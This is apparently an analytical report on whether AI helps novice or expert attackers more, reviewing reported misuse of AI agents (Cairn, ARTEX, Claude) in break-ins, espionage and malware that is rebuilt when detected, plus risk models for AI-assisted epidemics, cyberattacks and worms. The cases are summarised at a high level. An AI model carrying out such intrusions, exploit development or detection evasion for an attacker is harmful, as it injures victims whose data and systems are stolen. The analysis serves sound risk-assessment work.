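The least skilled attackers observed recently used Cairn, an open-source program that has AI models pursue a goal the user sets. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes research on these attackers by NorForge, a consultancy that specialises in isolating AI agents. Some of the attackers' instructions were as short as "fetch credit cards". Cairn found credit cards by exploiting basic mistakes, such as websites that let strangers upload harmful files. About 90% of the attempts failed, and the attackers spent roughly $4 per target, or $50 per successful break-in.

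Sanabria puts these people's technical ability close to zero, which would mean that AI supplied almost the whole attack. The evidence is that they gave crude instructions and left their own Cairn control panels unsecured, which let the researchers watch them. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the attackers knew enough about the field to adapt tools from hacking competitions to work with Cairn, and capable criminals can also be careless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a member of a data-theft ring who searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys while leaving some of his own exposed.

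Even with a 10% success rate, the $1,000 budget of an OC1 attacker, the amateur level of the operational capacity scale, would pay for about 20 break-ins at $50 per success. There also seem to be plenty of easy targets. Sanabria recalls that the criminals who broke into Uber in 2016 had more than 100,000 working logins and had used only two sets before the police arrested them. If weak targets outnumber attackers by that much, newcomers rarely compete for the same victim, so each adds nearly the full harm of their attacks.

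Ready-made tools widened the pool of attackers once before, in the era of script kiddies. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* describes that change as a split between skill and ability, because one skilled person could write an attack tool and anyone who downloaded it could use it. Schneier expects AI models that run on home computers to spread from person to person in the same way, without the safeguards that large companies add.

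With the old tools, a defence that stopped one script kiddie usually stopped them all. If a thousand people ran the same script against a repaired flaw, all of them failed. A reader of the essay objected on these grounds that the number of script kiddies hardly matters. The objection is weaker for AI agents, which can try something else when their first approach fails. A thousand people using agents are therefore less likely to fail together, although those who use the same model still share its weaknesses.

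The new tools also need less attention from the attacker. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study of ARTEX, another ready-made agent tool, by the security company Check Point. In one campaign, ARTEX's agents worked on 292 targets after the attacker had sent only the initial set-up. Attacks reported by 292 companies could therefore be the work of a single new criminal or of as many as 292.

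Using a ready-made tool is also no longer a sign that an attacker is a beginner. Anthropic found experienced criminals running PentAGI, a free tool of the same kind, alongside their own software.

### A lone activist and a group of students

In spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist used Anthropic's Claude models to attack 42 political parties, media outlets, think tanks and suppliers in Europe. The activist broke into at least 14 and took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases, including details of donors and party members. The activist used this data and older leaks to build a site where anyone could look up people connected with the targeted political movement.

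AI agents did much of the reconnaissance and code review. Claude also helped the activist write and test an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in common website software, and the attack worked on at least four sites. Anthropic says AI turned a low-level activist into the equivalent of an advanced, persistent hacking group, and that the search site was one person's work.

It is hard to judge how much the activist could have done alone. Running a month-long campaign on stolen AI accounts, disguising the traffic as that of the accounts' owners and managing several agents at once suggests a competent programmer, closer to the "technical participants" in RAND's trial than to its novices. If so, AI made up for a lack of colleagues more than a lack of basic skill. The activist would then be someone AI moved from small attacks to a campaign, and might well have been attacking already.

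The attackers with the best-documented backgrounds were in the middle of the skill range, trained but not yet professionals. Anthropic traced an espionage operation to a group in Changsha, China, that included two computing undergraduates. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another for an offensive hacking job.

The group had Claude search for unknown flaws in security products around the clock. One automated search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, and the group's own laboratory tests confirmed several flaws in a major security product. The group targeted about 50 organisations, took student records from an education company and obtained citizens' names and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Without AI, a few students would not have had the time to run several such projects at once, and they probably would have lacked the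 expertise too.

The students knew which products were worth studying and could test whether an apparent flaw was real. Somebody typing "fetch crypto" could not have directed the same search. The case illustrates how people in the middle can gain from AI, though one case can't show that they gain most. It also fits the suggestion from the biology literature that some training helps people ask better questions and check the answers.

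### State-linked groups

A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the well-known hacking group Midnight Blizzard, was already highly skilled. Groups like it have long written their own malware, used it until security products could detect it, and then rewritten it. Forcing them to spend time on rewriting was one of the main ways defenders could slow them down. In 2026 the group had AI agents check whether its malware was being detected and rebuild it if so. AI also set up the group's phishing infrastructure, sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data and carried out parts of the break-ins under human direction.

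The group targeted more than 20 organisations, chiefly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole mail records from at least eight and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. AI mostly supplied speed and labour. With these, the group could make more attempts and keep its access for longer, which could raise expected harm by increasing both the number of successes and the damage from each. Such a group could already carry out each step without AI. But if it can rebuild its tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them, it may eventually get into systems where it used to get caught.

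States had already moved quickly in this direction in 2025. Google's *AI risk and resilience* reports that early that year, state-sponsored groups used AI mainly to save time and largely failed to gain new offensive abilities from it. By November, Anthropic had disclosed a campaign by a Chinese state-linked group against about 30 organisations. MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026* reports that AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at four to six decision points per attempt. The group broke into only a few of its targets.

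*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) found that this group was more dangerous than others that misused Claude because of the software it had built around the model. The software let Claude run standard security tools, read the results and choose the next step. The group used 30 different hacking techniques, but dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk each used about as many. Building the software took engineering skill in 2025. Attackers can now download tools that do much the same, so the group's advantage lasted less than a year.

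### Google's claim about less-resourced attackers

In September 2026 Google's threat intelligence group concluded that AI was giving attackers with modest resources a reach once associated with states. Its main example was a criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud account. In under six hours, the criminal used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials. The AI agents handled errors by themselves. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes the attacker only as financially motivated and compares the campaign's scale and speed to those of larger groups.

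Whether this campaign is evidence of a wider pool of attackers depends on who ran it. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* attributes it to TeamPCP, a group that had been tampering with widely used open-source software since March and had written malware that is now publicly available. Other accounts of the same findings don't name the attacker. If SecurityWeek is right, the campaign is an example of capable criminals working faster, and "lesser-resourced" means that they lack a state's staff and money. We could then infer little from it about what a beginner could do.

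The comparison with states is also about scale. Stealing thousands of credentials from whoever happens to be vulnerable takes less skill than breaking into one well-defended ministry and staying undetected for a year, so a small group may match a state at the first without coming close at the second.

CyberInsider reports that the assessment draws on investigations by Mandiant (Google's incident-response business), Google's tracking of known groups, and activity that its own platforms detected. These sources give Google an unusually broad view, since Mandiant sees victims whose attackers never used a Google product. But they aren't a representative sample of all attacks. Organisations that hire Mandiant tend to be large and to know that something has gone wrong, and small firms robbed by beginners may never appear. The findings are therefore good evidence that such attacks happen, but much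 weaker evidence of how common they are.

Anthropic goes further than Google, arguing that intent has replaced sophistication as the main difference between criminal and state-sponsored attackers. CyberScoop summarised its findings as the end of the state hackers' skill advantage. Anthropic's own cases support a narrower claim, because people still chose the targets, reviewed what the AI found and decided how to make money from it. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. AI can do the labour of a plan like the Russian group's, but somebody had to know which hotel guests mattered. That group reached its targets by compromising companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and then picking out guests connected with Ukraine.

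### Evidence of a higher ceiling

The most direct sign of new capability is AI's role in finding zero-days, flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that Google had, for the first time, seen an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have stopped the attack in time. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) that there are "probably many more" that Google can't trace to AI. His claim is reasonable, because an exploit rarely contains proof of how it was written, but it is a guess about cases nobody has identified.

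Capable groups were hoarding zero-days long before AI. Using AI to find more of them raises the ceiling on harm only if it lets the best attackers do more damage than was possible before. When AI helps a lone activist find one, it widens the pool of capable attackers, because the activist has gained an ability that used to belong to specialists. The discovery of a zero-day can therefore support either hypothesis, depending on who holds the exploit and what they do with it.

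So far, attackers have used familiar methods. Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summed up the cases as cheaper attacks. Google reached a similar view in November. *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026) reports Hultquist as saying that the latest attacks exploit problems organisations have left unfixed, but much faster and on a much larger scale.

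In another case, AI helped an attacker use methods they already knew against more companies, but it did not get them into the best-defended target. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously robbed hotel-booking and financial companies began attacking AI companies in 2026. After one successful break-in, the attacker tried the same method on about 30 AI companies in four days. Their main goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, and they tried more than a dozen routes to it, all of which failed.

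The observed attacks are still weak evidence that the most skilled attackers can do no more than before. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved the company's most capable models, so they show only what attackers did with weaker ones. A state that had found a new way into a hard target would also try hard to keep it from being reported.

### What the counts can and cannot show

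Individual cases may be flukes, but Guru and colleagues examined a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

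Attackers also asked less often for help writing malware or phishing messages and more often for help exploring a network and taking data out of it, which implies that they were already inside. Low- and mid-skilled attackers were part of this shift. But attackers on only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude to spread from one machine to another inside a network. These accounts had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for the whole sample.

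Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between attackers' assessed skill and their risk score, after removing technical sophistication from the score so that skill wasn't compared with itself. Differences in assessed skill therefore account for about 8% of the variation in risk (0.28 squared). Taken at face value, this strongly supports levelling, since an attacker's skill would be a poor predictor of how dangerous their use of AI was.

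The figure could be low even if skill matters a good deal. Analysts judged skill largely from what people did with Claude, but AI help makes skill harder to judge that way, and measurement error tends to weaken correlations. The sample also included only accounts with enough recorded activity to classify in detail, which probably left out many beginners who gave up after failing. Including them would strengthen the link between skill and risk. And the score measures how worrying a case looks rather than how much harm it did.

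The rise from 33% to 56% also has several possible explanations. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, and Claude itself improved over the year, so the same people could have reached higher scores by asking the same questions. Even a rise in the number of banned accounts would not establish that there were more attackers, because it could reflect growth in Claude's user base or one person opening several accounts.

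Figures on speed have the same weakness. Google's November findings, as Mancini reports them, describe attackers whose AI systems watch for software updates, work out which flaw each update repairs and build an attack on anyone who hasn't installed it. That should shorten the time between a repair and the first attack, whether the attackers are beginners using a downloaded tool or states using their own. A shorter time is therefore evidence of a problem for defenders, but not of which kind of attacker is causing it.

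The share of identified attackers with no earlier record, counted the same way each year, would be more useful, as would the success rates of known groups before and after they adopted AI. Police and courts have some of the data on earlier records because they learn suspects' histories, but they take years to produce it.

### Who gets into the record

Clumsy attackers are easier to catch, so the record of observed attacks can greatly overstate the share of novices and miss large changes among experts, who are the most dangerous attackers. Suppose 1,000 novices and 100 experts attack with AI in a year, and investigators identify 20% of the novices and 2% of the experts. The record will contain 200 novices and two experts, a ratio of 100 to 1 when the true ratio is 10 to 1. If the number of experts then doubles, the record grows by only two cases, which nobody would notice. A 10% increase in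 novices would add 20 cases.

Published case studies have the opposite bias. Anthropic selects its most notable and novel cases, which it warns aren't typical misuse, and this favours ambitious attackers over the many who try something crude and fail. The Cairn study could include only people who had left their panels open. Nobody can use one set of cases to correct the other, because neither includes a count of the attackers it missed.

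AI companies also see only their own users. None of them can see someone who runs an open model on private hardware, an option that appeals most to careful, technically able people. ITPro reports that during a campaign against American medical facilities, a Chinese-linked group ran a local model inside cloud systems it had broken into. Mousicos says cheap Chinese models are also popular with criminals. As careful attackers leave closely monitored services, the ones who remain will look less skilled, even if attackers as a whole haven't changed.

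Attackers' skill is also hard to judge from observed attacks because AI hides it. Investigators used to infer from well-made tools and a well-run operation that they were dealing with professionals, but the same polished work may now come from a beginner with a good model. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of who is behind an attack. Stolen accounts add to the problem, because the activity appears to come from the account's rightful owner.

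The companies that publish these findings also have commercial interests in them. Google used its November announcement to promote its own AI defences, and Check Point sells protection against the attacks it studies. Specific details, such as 14 organisations breached out of 42, therefore deserve more weight than announcements of a new era, though these interests are no reason to doubt that the cases happened.

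### Why biology has almost no such record

Hacking leaves traces with the victim, the AI company and sometimes the police, and it happens often enough for patterns to emerge. Attempts to make a biological weapon are extremely rare. Righetti's central figures imply that two or three people a year worldwide spend a month trying to make a virus as a weapon, and that nearly all of them lack the ability to finish. If one in ten of these attempts became public and AI doubled their number, known cases would rise from about one every four years to one every two, and it would take decades to tell that rise from chance.

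AI companies also see much less of a biological attack than of a cyberattack. When an AI agent breaks into a network, the company's logs may contain the whole operation and its result. A person growing a virus does that work offline, so the company has at most a series of questions, many of which a student or a vaccine researcher might also ask. Anthropic's September report lists biological misuse among its seven kinds of harm, but banning an account rarely reveals whether its owner had a laboratory, any practical skill or a serious plan. Governments that know more have good reason to keep the details secret.

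The famous biological cases, Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 anthrax letters, happened long before these models existed, so they can't show what AI adds. Estimates of the chance of success with AI must therefore rely on trials and expert judgement, and estimates of the intent rate on old cases and loose analogies. Records of real hacking attacks do show that beginners, students and state-linked groups have all used AI, but not how many attackers belong to each group.

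## Risk models that combine the pieces

Trials measure how much AI helps, and records of attacks show who uses it, but together they don't supply every number needed to calculate expected harm. Modellers estimate the rest by judgement and then multiply the numbers together. The most detailed public models cover a lone attacker who starts an epidemic, nine kinds of cyberattack, and computer worms that destroy data. Their results differ on who gains from AI, partly because of choices the modellers made before estimating anything.

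### Who supplies the risk of an epidemic

Righetti compares today's risk with a scenario in which AI passes two tests. In a controlled trial, it raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus in a laboratory within three months by 10 percentage points. It also helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9, compared with 3.5 for teams that had only the internet in a 2023 study. The scenario leaves out any new safeguards. Multiplying the inputs in his summary table, group by group, shows where the risk comes from. Arrows run from today's value to the value with AI:

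| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering bachelors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Success in the laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Success with practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 (no change) | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected releases per 1,000 years | 6.0 → 12.1 | 2.0 → 43.6 | 0.7 → 13.2 |
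| Share of the risk | 70% → 18% | 23% → 63% | 8% → 19% |

Today biologists with doctorates account for about 70% of the risk, although they make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted. With AI, graduates account for 63% of the risk, and the biologists' share falls to 18% even though the risk from them doubles. Righetti's own simulations of today's risk give the same split as the table. He puts the yearly chance of an attack at 0.35% from biologists, 0.1% from graduates and 0.05% from everyone else.

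The risk from graduates grows 22-fold because their laboratory success rate rises 11-fold and their intent rate doubles. Biologists start with a laboratory success rate of 20%, so even perfect help in the laboratory could multiply their risk by at most five.

Altogether, expected releases rise from 8.7 to 69 per 1,000 years. Righetti gives each release a 20% chance of starting an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, so the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.17% to 1.4%. His published figures, which come from simulations, are 0.15% and about 1.0%.

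Graduates don't need such a large gain to overtake biologists as the larger source of risk. They do so once their laboratory success rate reaches about 3%. This threshold is the same with today's other inputs and with those of the AI scenario, because the scenario doubles both the biologists' success and the graduates' intent, and the two changes cancel out. Righetti's range for the graduates' success rate today is 0.1% to 4%, so graduates may already be the larger source of risk.

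The biologists' intent rate matters even more, because Righetti's range for it runs from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million people a year. At the bottom of that range, with all else equal, biologists would account for 19% of the risk today and 2% with AI. At the top, they would account for 96% today and 68% with AI. No trial can narrow this range, because it concerns people's intentions rather than their abilities.

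Before entering a real trial result in the model, an analyst should also adjust it for people who give up. The trial that defines the scenario would measure people who work for three months, but Righetti estimates that only 32% of would-be attackers last that long. If AI raised success to 11% for those people and did nothing for the rest, the average graduate would have a 3.5% chance of success, and graduates and biologists would contribute roughly equal risk. That 3.5% is a low estimate, since people who keep going for a year should do better than 11% and AI may let some succeed within a month.

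### How much of the increase comes from skill

Righetti doubles the intent rate of graduates and of everyone else because more people might try if they knew that AI had improved their chances. This is plausible, but he has no data for the size of the effect. The summary table's inputs allow the two changes to be separated:

| Yearly chance of an epidemic | Intent as today | Intent doubled outside the biologists |
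|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success as today | 0.17% | 0.23% |
| Laboratory success with AI | 0.81% | 1.38% |

Better laboratory skills alone multiply the risk by 4.7, and higher intent alone multiplies it by 1.3. Together they multiply it by 7.9, a rise of 1.2 percentage points. Skill alone accounts for 0.64 points of that rise and intent alone for 0.05. The remaining 0.51 arises only when both change, because the extra people who try are also more likely to succeed. Intent therefore adds only 0.05 points if an analyst changes it before skill, but 0.56 if the analyst changes it afterwards.

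Righetti found the same interaction when he varied the inputs for the graduates in his simulations. When he raised only their laboratory success, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only their intent, to one per million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. When he raised both, expected deaths exceeded 100,000.

Graduates would still become the largest group without the assumed change in intent, with 54% of the risk. But the trial would directly support only the part of the skill effect that comes from the graduates' gain, which adds 0.40 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. The other 0.24 points come from Righetti's assumptions that AI doubles the biologists' laboratory success and raises everyone else's tenfold. If AI raised only the graduates' laboratory success and did not change intent, the yearly chance would be about 0.57%, a little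 over three times today's.

### Reading the published totals

The summary table mislabels one row in a way that could reverse the main result. The row for practical obstacles is labelled as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", with 67% for biologists and 33% for the others. The detailed tables, which give biologists a 65% chance of success, show that these are success rates. A reader who took the label literally would give biologists a 33% chance of success and everyone else 67%. Graduates would then account for 48% of today's risk and biologists 36%, so AI would not change which group contributes most. The total would still be 0.17%, so checking it against the published figure wouldn't reveal the mistake.

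Other differences between the tables matter less. The summary gives people without a relevant degree a 0.1% chance of success in the laboratory, compared with 0.05% in the detailed table. The success rate for novices facing practical obstacles also differs between them. With the detailed tables' figures, the biologists' share today is 76% instead of 70%, and the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, which matches the published result.

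The published totals also differ from simple multiplication because they are medians, which don't add or multiply as averages do. Righetti runs the model 100,000 times, each time drawing every input at random from its range, and reports the middle result. His figures for the chance of an attack by each of the three groups add up to 0.5% a year, but his combined figure is 1%. Most runs give a moderate result for each group, but a few give a very high one. Combining the groups gives each run more chances to include a very high result, which raises the median.

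The effect is largest for deaths. Righetti reports that expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (90% range 146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). Multiplying the summary table's inputs gives about 4,300 and 34,000. The table uses 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. If deaths follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that range implies a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. The 2.5 million is therefore close to a mean, while the totals of 2,000 and 14,000 are medians.

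Expected harm should be added up using means, because they give rare catastrophic outcomes their full weight. If the totals are also roughly lognormal, their means are about four times their medians, or around 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000. Righetti values the 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion and concludes that the scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Using the means, the scenario would exceed that threshold by a wider margin.

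### When AI also finds a worse virus

Righetti's more severe scenario adds a test of scientific discovery, in which a team of experts uses AI to design a virus that most judges on a government-appointed panel consider comparable to COVID-19. The number of capable people stays at his simulated figure of 981,000, compared with 89,000 today. The chance that a release starts an epidemic rises from 20% to 30%, and deaths per epidemic rise from 2.5 million to 10 million. He estimates the resulting risk at 1.3% a year, with 52,000 expected deaths.

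This scenario combines more attackers with a more dangerous virus. Righetti gives all three groups the same virus, so their shares of expected deaths don't change. That assumption would be right if the design leaked or any user could get it from the AI, but wrong if only trained biologists could obtain the design or turn it into a working virus.

Suppose only biologists could use the new virus, and everyone else had the same viruses as before. Biologists would still carry out 18% of the releases but would account for 56% of expected deaths. Which group matters most would then depend on who could use the discovery, and Righetti didn't set out to estimate that. He focused on people with few resources because he thought AI was most likely to make a difference to them. He suggests that later models could let the severity of an epidemic depend on the attacker.

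### What the reviewers thought

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Righetti had chosen specialists with differing published views, and asked each reviewer to spend about five hours on the task. After seeing one another's reasoning, the reviewers could revise their answers. They could also give a final estimate that differed from the one their inputs implied.

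| | Today | With AI help in the laboratory and with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic: Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Yearly chance: all reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Yearly chance: specialists only | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths a year: Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Expected deaths: all reviewers | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Expected deaths: specialists only | 5,000 | 7,000 |

These are medians, and the agreement is weaker than it looks. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates, which probably drew their own towards his. Even so, some reviewers gave 90% ranges that didn't overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute's larger survey is a useful check because its participants hadn't seen his numbers. Righetti found their answers broadly similar to his for the scenario with a new virus.

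The specialists differed most from Righetti on how many people AI would make capable. With AI, their median estimate rose from 75,000 people to 350,000, less than fivefold, while his estimate rose elevenfold. Superforecasters gave higher estimates than Righetti of people's willingness to attack, with a range for graduates about three times as high as his. Both groups of reviewers thought the chance of a release starting an epidemic depended on the attacker's education, whereas Righetti used 20% for everyone.

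Uncertainty grew with each step of the calculation. The reviewers' typical range spanned about a factor of ten for the number of capable people, a factor of 100 for the chance of an epidemic and a factor of 1,000 for deaths. The difference between today and the AI scenario is smaller than the uncertainty about either. An analyst can still be fairly confident that risk rises, because the most uncertain inputs, such as the biologists' intent and the deaths per epidemic, are the same in both cases.

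### Nine kinds of cyberattack

For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues built a separate model for each of nine scenarios and measured harm in dollars a year. The last column below shows how their estimate of total harm changed between a world with little or no use of AI and one where attackers had unrestricted access to the best models of autumn 2025:

| Attacker | Attack | Target | Harm with AI |
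|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and false invoices | Small and medium firms | Rose most |
| OC2 | Data theft using bought passwords, then extortion | Small and medium organisations | Rose |
| OC2 | Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | Small and medium firms | Rose |
| OC3 | Flooding websites with traffic to knock them offline | Banks, shops and telecoms firms | Rose |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Firms with 75 to 250 staff | Rose |
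| OC3 | Ransomware | Firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Fell |
| OC4 | Cutting off electricity | Regional utility | Rose |
| OC4 | Cutting off electricity | Utility serving several states | Rose |
| OC5 | Espionage with malware that keeps rewriting itself | Large defence contractor | Fell |

Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success causes. The chance of success is the product of the chances of passing several steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Estimators gave the chance for each step assuming the attacker had passed the previous one. This partly avoids the error of treating each step as if a new, average attacker were attempting it.

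To connect these quantities with AI, estimators looked at problems from the Cybench hacking tests and from BountyBench, which uses 40 flaws from real bug-bounty programmes. They estimated each quantity for an attacker whose AI could solve problems up to a given difficulty. The best models at the time solved about 55% of the Cybench problems and 12.5% of the BountyBench ones. Murray and colleagues also modelled an AI that could solve all of them, which is probably closer to the models of late 2026. Estimated harm was again considerably higher with that AI.

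Amateur phishing gained most from the AI models of 2025 because those models could already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. Otherwise, AI didn't consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. None of the four quantities was the main cause of the increase in every scenario.

These gains are relative to each scenario's starting point, so a small relative gain for a costly attack such as ransomware could add more harm than a large one for amateur phishing. Adding up the harm from all nine scenarios also wouldn't give the total harm from AI-assisted hacking, because Murray and colleagues had to define each scenario narrowly to estimate it.

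### Better attacks, more attacks and bigger targets

Murray and colleagues split the effect of AI into efficacy uplift, volume uplift and target uplift. In their models, AI from 2025 improved efficacy, the chance that an attack succeeds, in every scenario except espionage and data theft with bought passwords. Volume, the number of attacks per year, rose most for phishing and data theft. Each data theft attempt was no more likely to succeed, so the extra harm came from more attempts.

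The number of attempts per attacker was never the main source of change. The estimates were based on the assumption that the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would stop attackers from making many more attempts. That assumption is now much less plausible, because AI agents in the ARTEX campaign worked on 292 targets after one initial set-up. One person can now launch far more attacks than these estimates allow.

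Target uplift is the extent to which AI lets attackers move on to larger, richer or better-defended victims. It matters for expected harm because it can raise the damage per successful attack even if the type of attack stays the same. In the ransomware models, a gang seeks an average payment of about $100,000 from a small firm and $1 million from a large one. A gang that moved from small firms to large ones could succeed a tenth as often and still collect as much per attempt.

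Target uplift has no simple formula, so Murray and colleagues compared pairs of scenarios with the same type of attacker and targets of different sizes. For ransomware, they found little sign that AI shifted gangs toward larger targets. AI increased the number of gangs attacking small firms and their yearly successes, but it hardly changed the number attacking large firms.

As AI improved, the number of attackers rose more for the large electricity company than for the small one, which suggests some target uplift. But the number of successful attacks rose less for the large company. AI might therefore lead more groups to try a harder target before it makes them much better at succeeding.

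### Why the espionage estimate fell

The estimates behind the comparison came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 imitating five security specialists with different backgrounds, because getting thousands of estimates from people would have taken too long. One human specialist then checked the results for implausible values. It would still be surprising if AI made the most capable spies less dangerous.

The simulated experts often predicted that 2025's AI tools would mislead highly skilled attackers or slow them down. They accepted that a top state group could limit these problems, but small reductions in all four quantities multiplied into a larger one. This reasoning may have been partly right about the models of the time. But by 2026, a Russian espionage group was using AI to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it, which is close to what the scenario describes.

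The fall was also partly an artefact of how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the models convert a lowest, a most likely and a highest value into a mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the damage from an attack without AI is most likely $2 million, but could be anywhere from $1 million to $50 million. The mean is $9.8 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely value to $3 million, with a range from $2 million to $8 million. The mean is now $3.7 million. The mean has fallen by 63% even though the most likely value rose, because the new range leaves out the rare attacks that cause more than $8 million in damage.

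Murray and colleagues saw this pattern in the espionage scenario and in ransomware against large firms, where the simulated experts also lowered the expected payment. The falls in these two scenarios are therefore weak evidence that AI failed to help the attackers. The artefact could also have reduced the gains in other scenarios without making them negative.

Nine of the 43 invited human experts took part, and they covered only ransomware against small firms. They expected AI to increase total harm much more than the simulated experts did, and their estimates of the increase could be more than ten times as high. The gap came mainly from estimates of the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage, which were up to 70% lower among the simulated experts. If all three estimates were 70% lower, their product would be smaller by a factor of 37.

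The nine human experts could be wrong too, and their average depended heavily on a small chance of very large losses. The ranking of the scenarios would still hold if the simulated experts underestimated every scenario by the same factor, but there is no evidence that they did, because the comparison covers only one level of attacker. The lack of a trend with skill may therefore be a real feature of cyberattacks or result from the simulated experts' errors. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

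### Who could build a worm

A worm is malware that spreads from computer to computer by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), another GovAI report, models worms that encrypt, erase or corrupt data. The hardest part of building one is developing an "elite exploit", the report's term for an exploit that works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. Halstead and Righetti and the specialists they surveyed think developing such an exploit is often at least ten times as hard as the rest of the work.

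Their scenario places AI's effect in the middle of the skill range. They assume that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers working alone to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. They also assume that the model has no safeguards and anyone can download it. Under these conditions, the first major worm would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion to expected annual damage. The surveyed experts and superforecasters roughly tripled their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026.

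This would mainly increase the number of attackers who can build such worms, rather than what the most capable attackers can do, since states have already built them. The argument also requires many of the newly capable hackers to be willing to release one. In support, Halstead and Righetti point out that individuals regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005, before better security made it much harder. Their other main example is from 2017, when a group leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry, which caused about $1 billion of damage, and NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion.

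The leak is good evidence that the exploit was the bottleneck, but weaker evidence about individuals' willingness to attack. Anyone could have used the leaked exploits, yet states have carried out the major worm attacks of recent years. Lone hackers may have lacked the time or some other skill, or preferred crimes that paid better. The survey's respondents disagreed a lot about the abilities of mid-level attackers and about whether states would launch such worms.

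The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was much better than earlier models at developing exploits. The median specialist expected AI to reach the assumed level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, and can't rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos would already be enough.

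### How the models' assumptions shape their answers

| | Groups | What AI can change | Assumptions that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Three levels of education | Laboratory success and intent, plus the virus in one scenario | Biologists' intent and the size of the graduates' gain |
| Murray and colleagues | Attackers from OC1 to OC5, each with a set attack and target | Attackers, attempts, success and damage | Simulated experts' estimates of unbounded quantities |
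| Halstead and Righetti | Hackers and states with different abilities | Who can develop an elite exploit | The 25% success rate and willingness to release a worm |

The epidemic and worm models each compare attackers of different ability attempting the same kind of attack. In the nine cyber scenarios, the type of attack changes with the attacker's level. Amateurs send phishing emails, and the most capable states spy on a defence contractor. A difference between these two scenarios could come from the attackers' skill or from how much AI helps with emails compared with espionage. To isolate skill, the modellers would have to estimate the same attack on the same target for attackers at two or more levels.

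The choice of scenarios also affects the cyber models' results. Murray and colleagues left out combinations where they expected AI to make little difference, so it isn't surprising that harm rose in most of the rest. They also left out attacks that were unrealistic without AI, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, but a capable AI might make those attacks possible. If no amateur can attack a power station today, the baseline is zero, and no ratio can describe the increase. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a different method, in which experts estimate the number of attacks directly.

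None of the three is well suited to measuring how far AI raises the ceiling for experts. The cyber models let damage increase but keep the type of attack fixed, so they can't include an attack that nobody has thought of. The worm scenario mainly gives more people an ability that states already have. Righetti's scenario with a new virus raises the ceiling, but equally for everyone. His choice of what to model therefore partly explains the small share of risk he assigns to experts after AI arrives.

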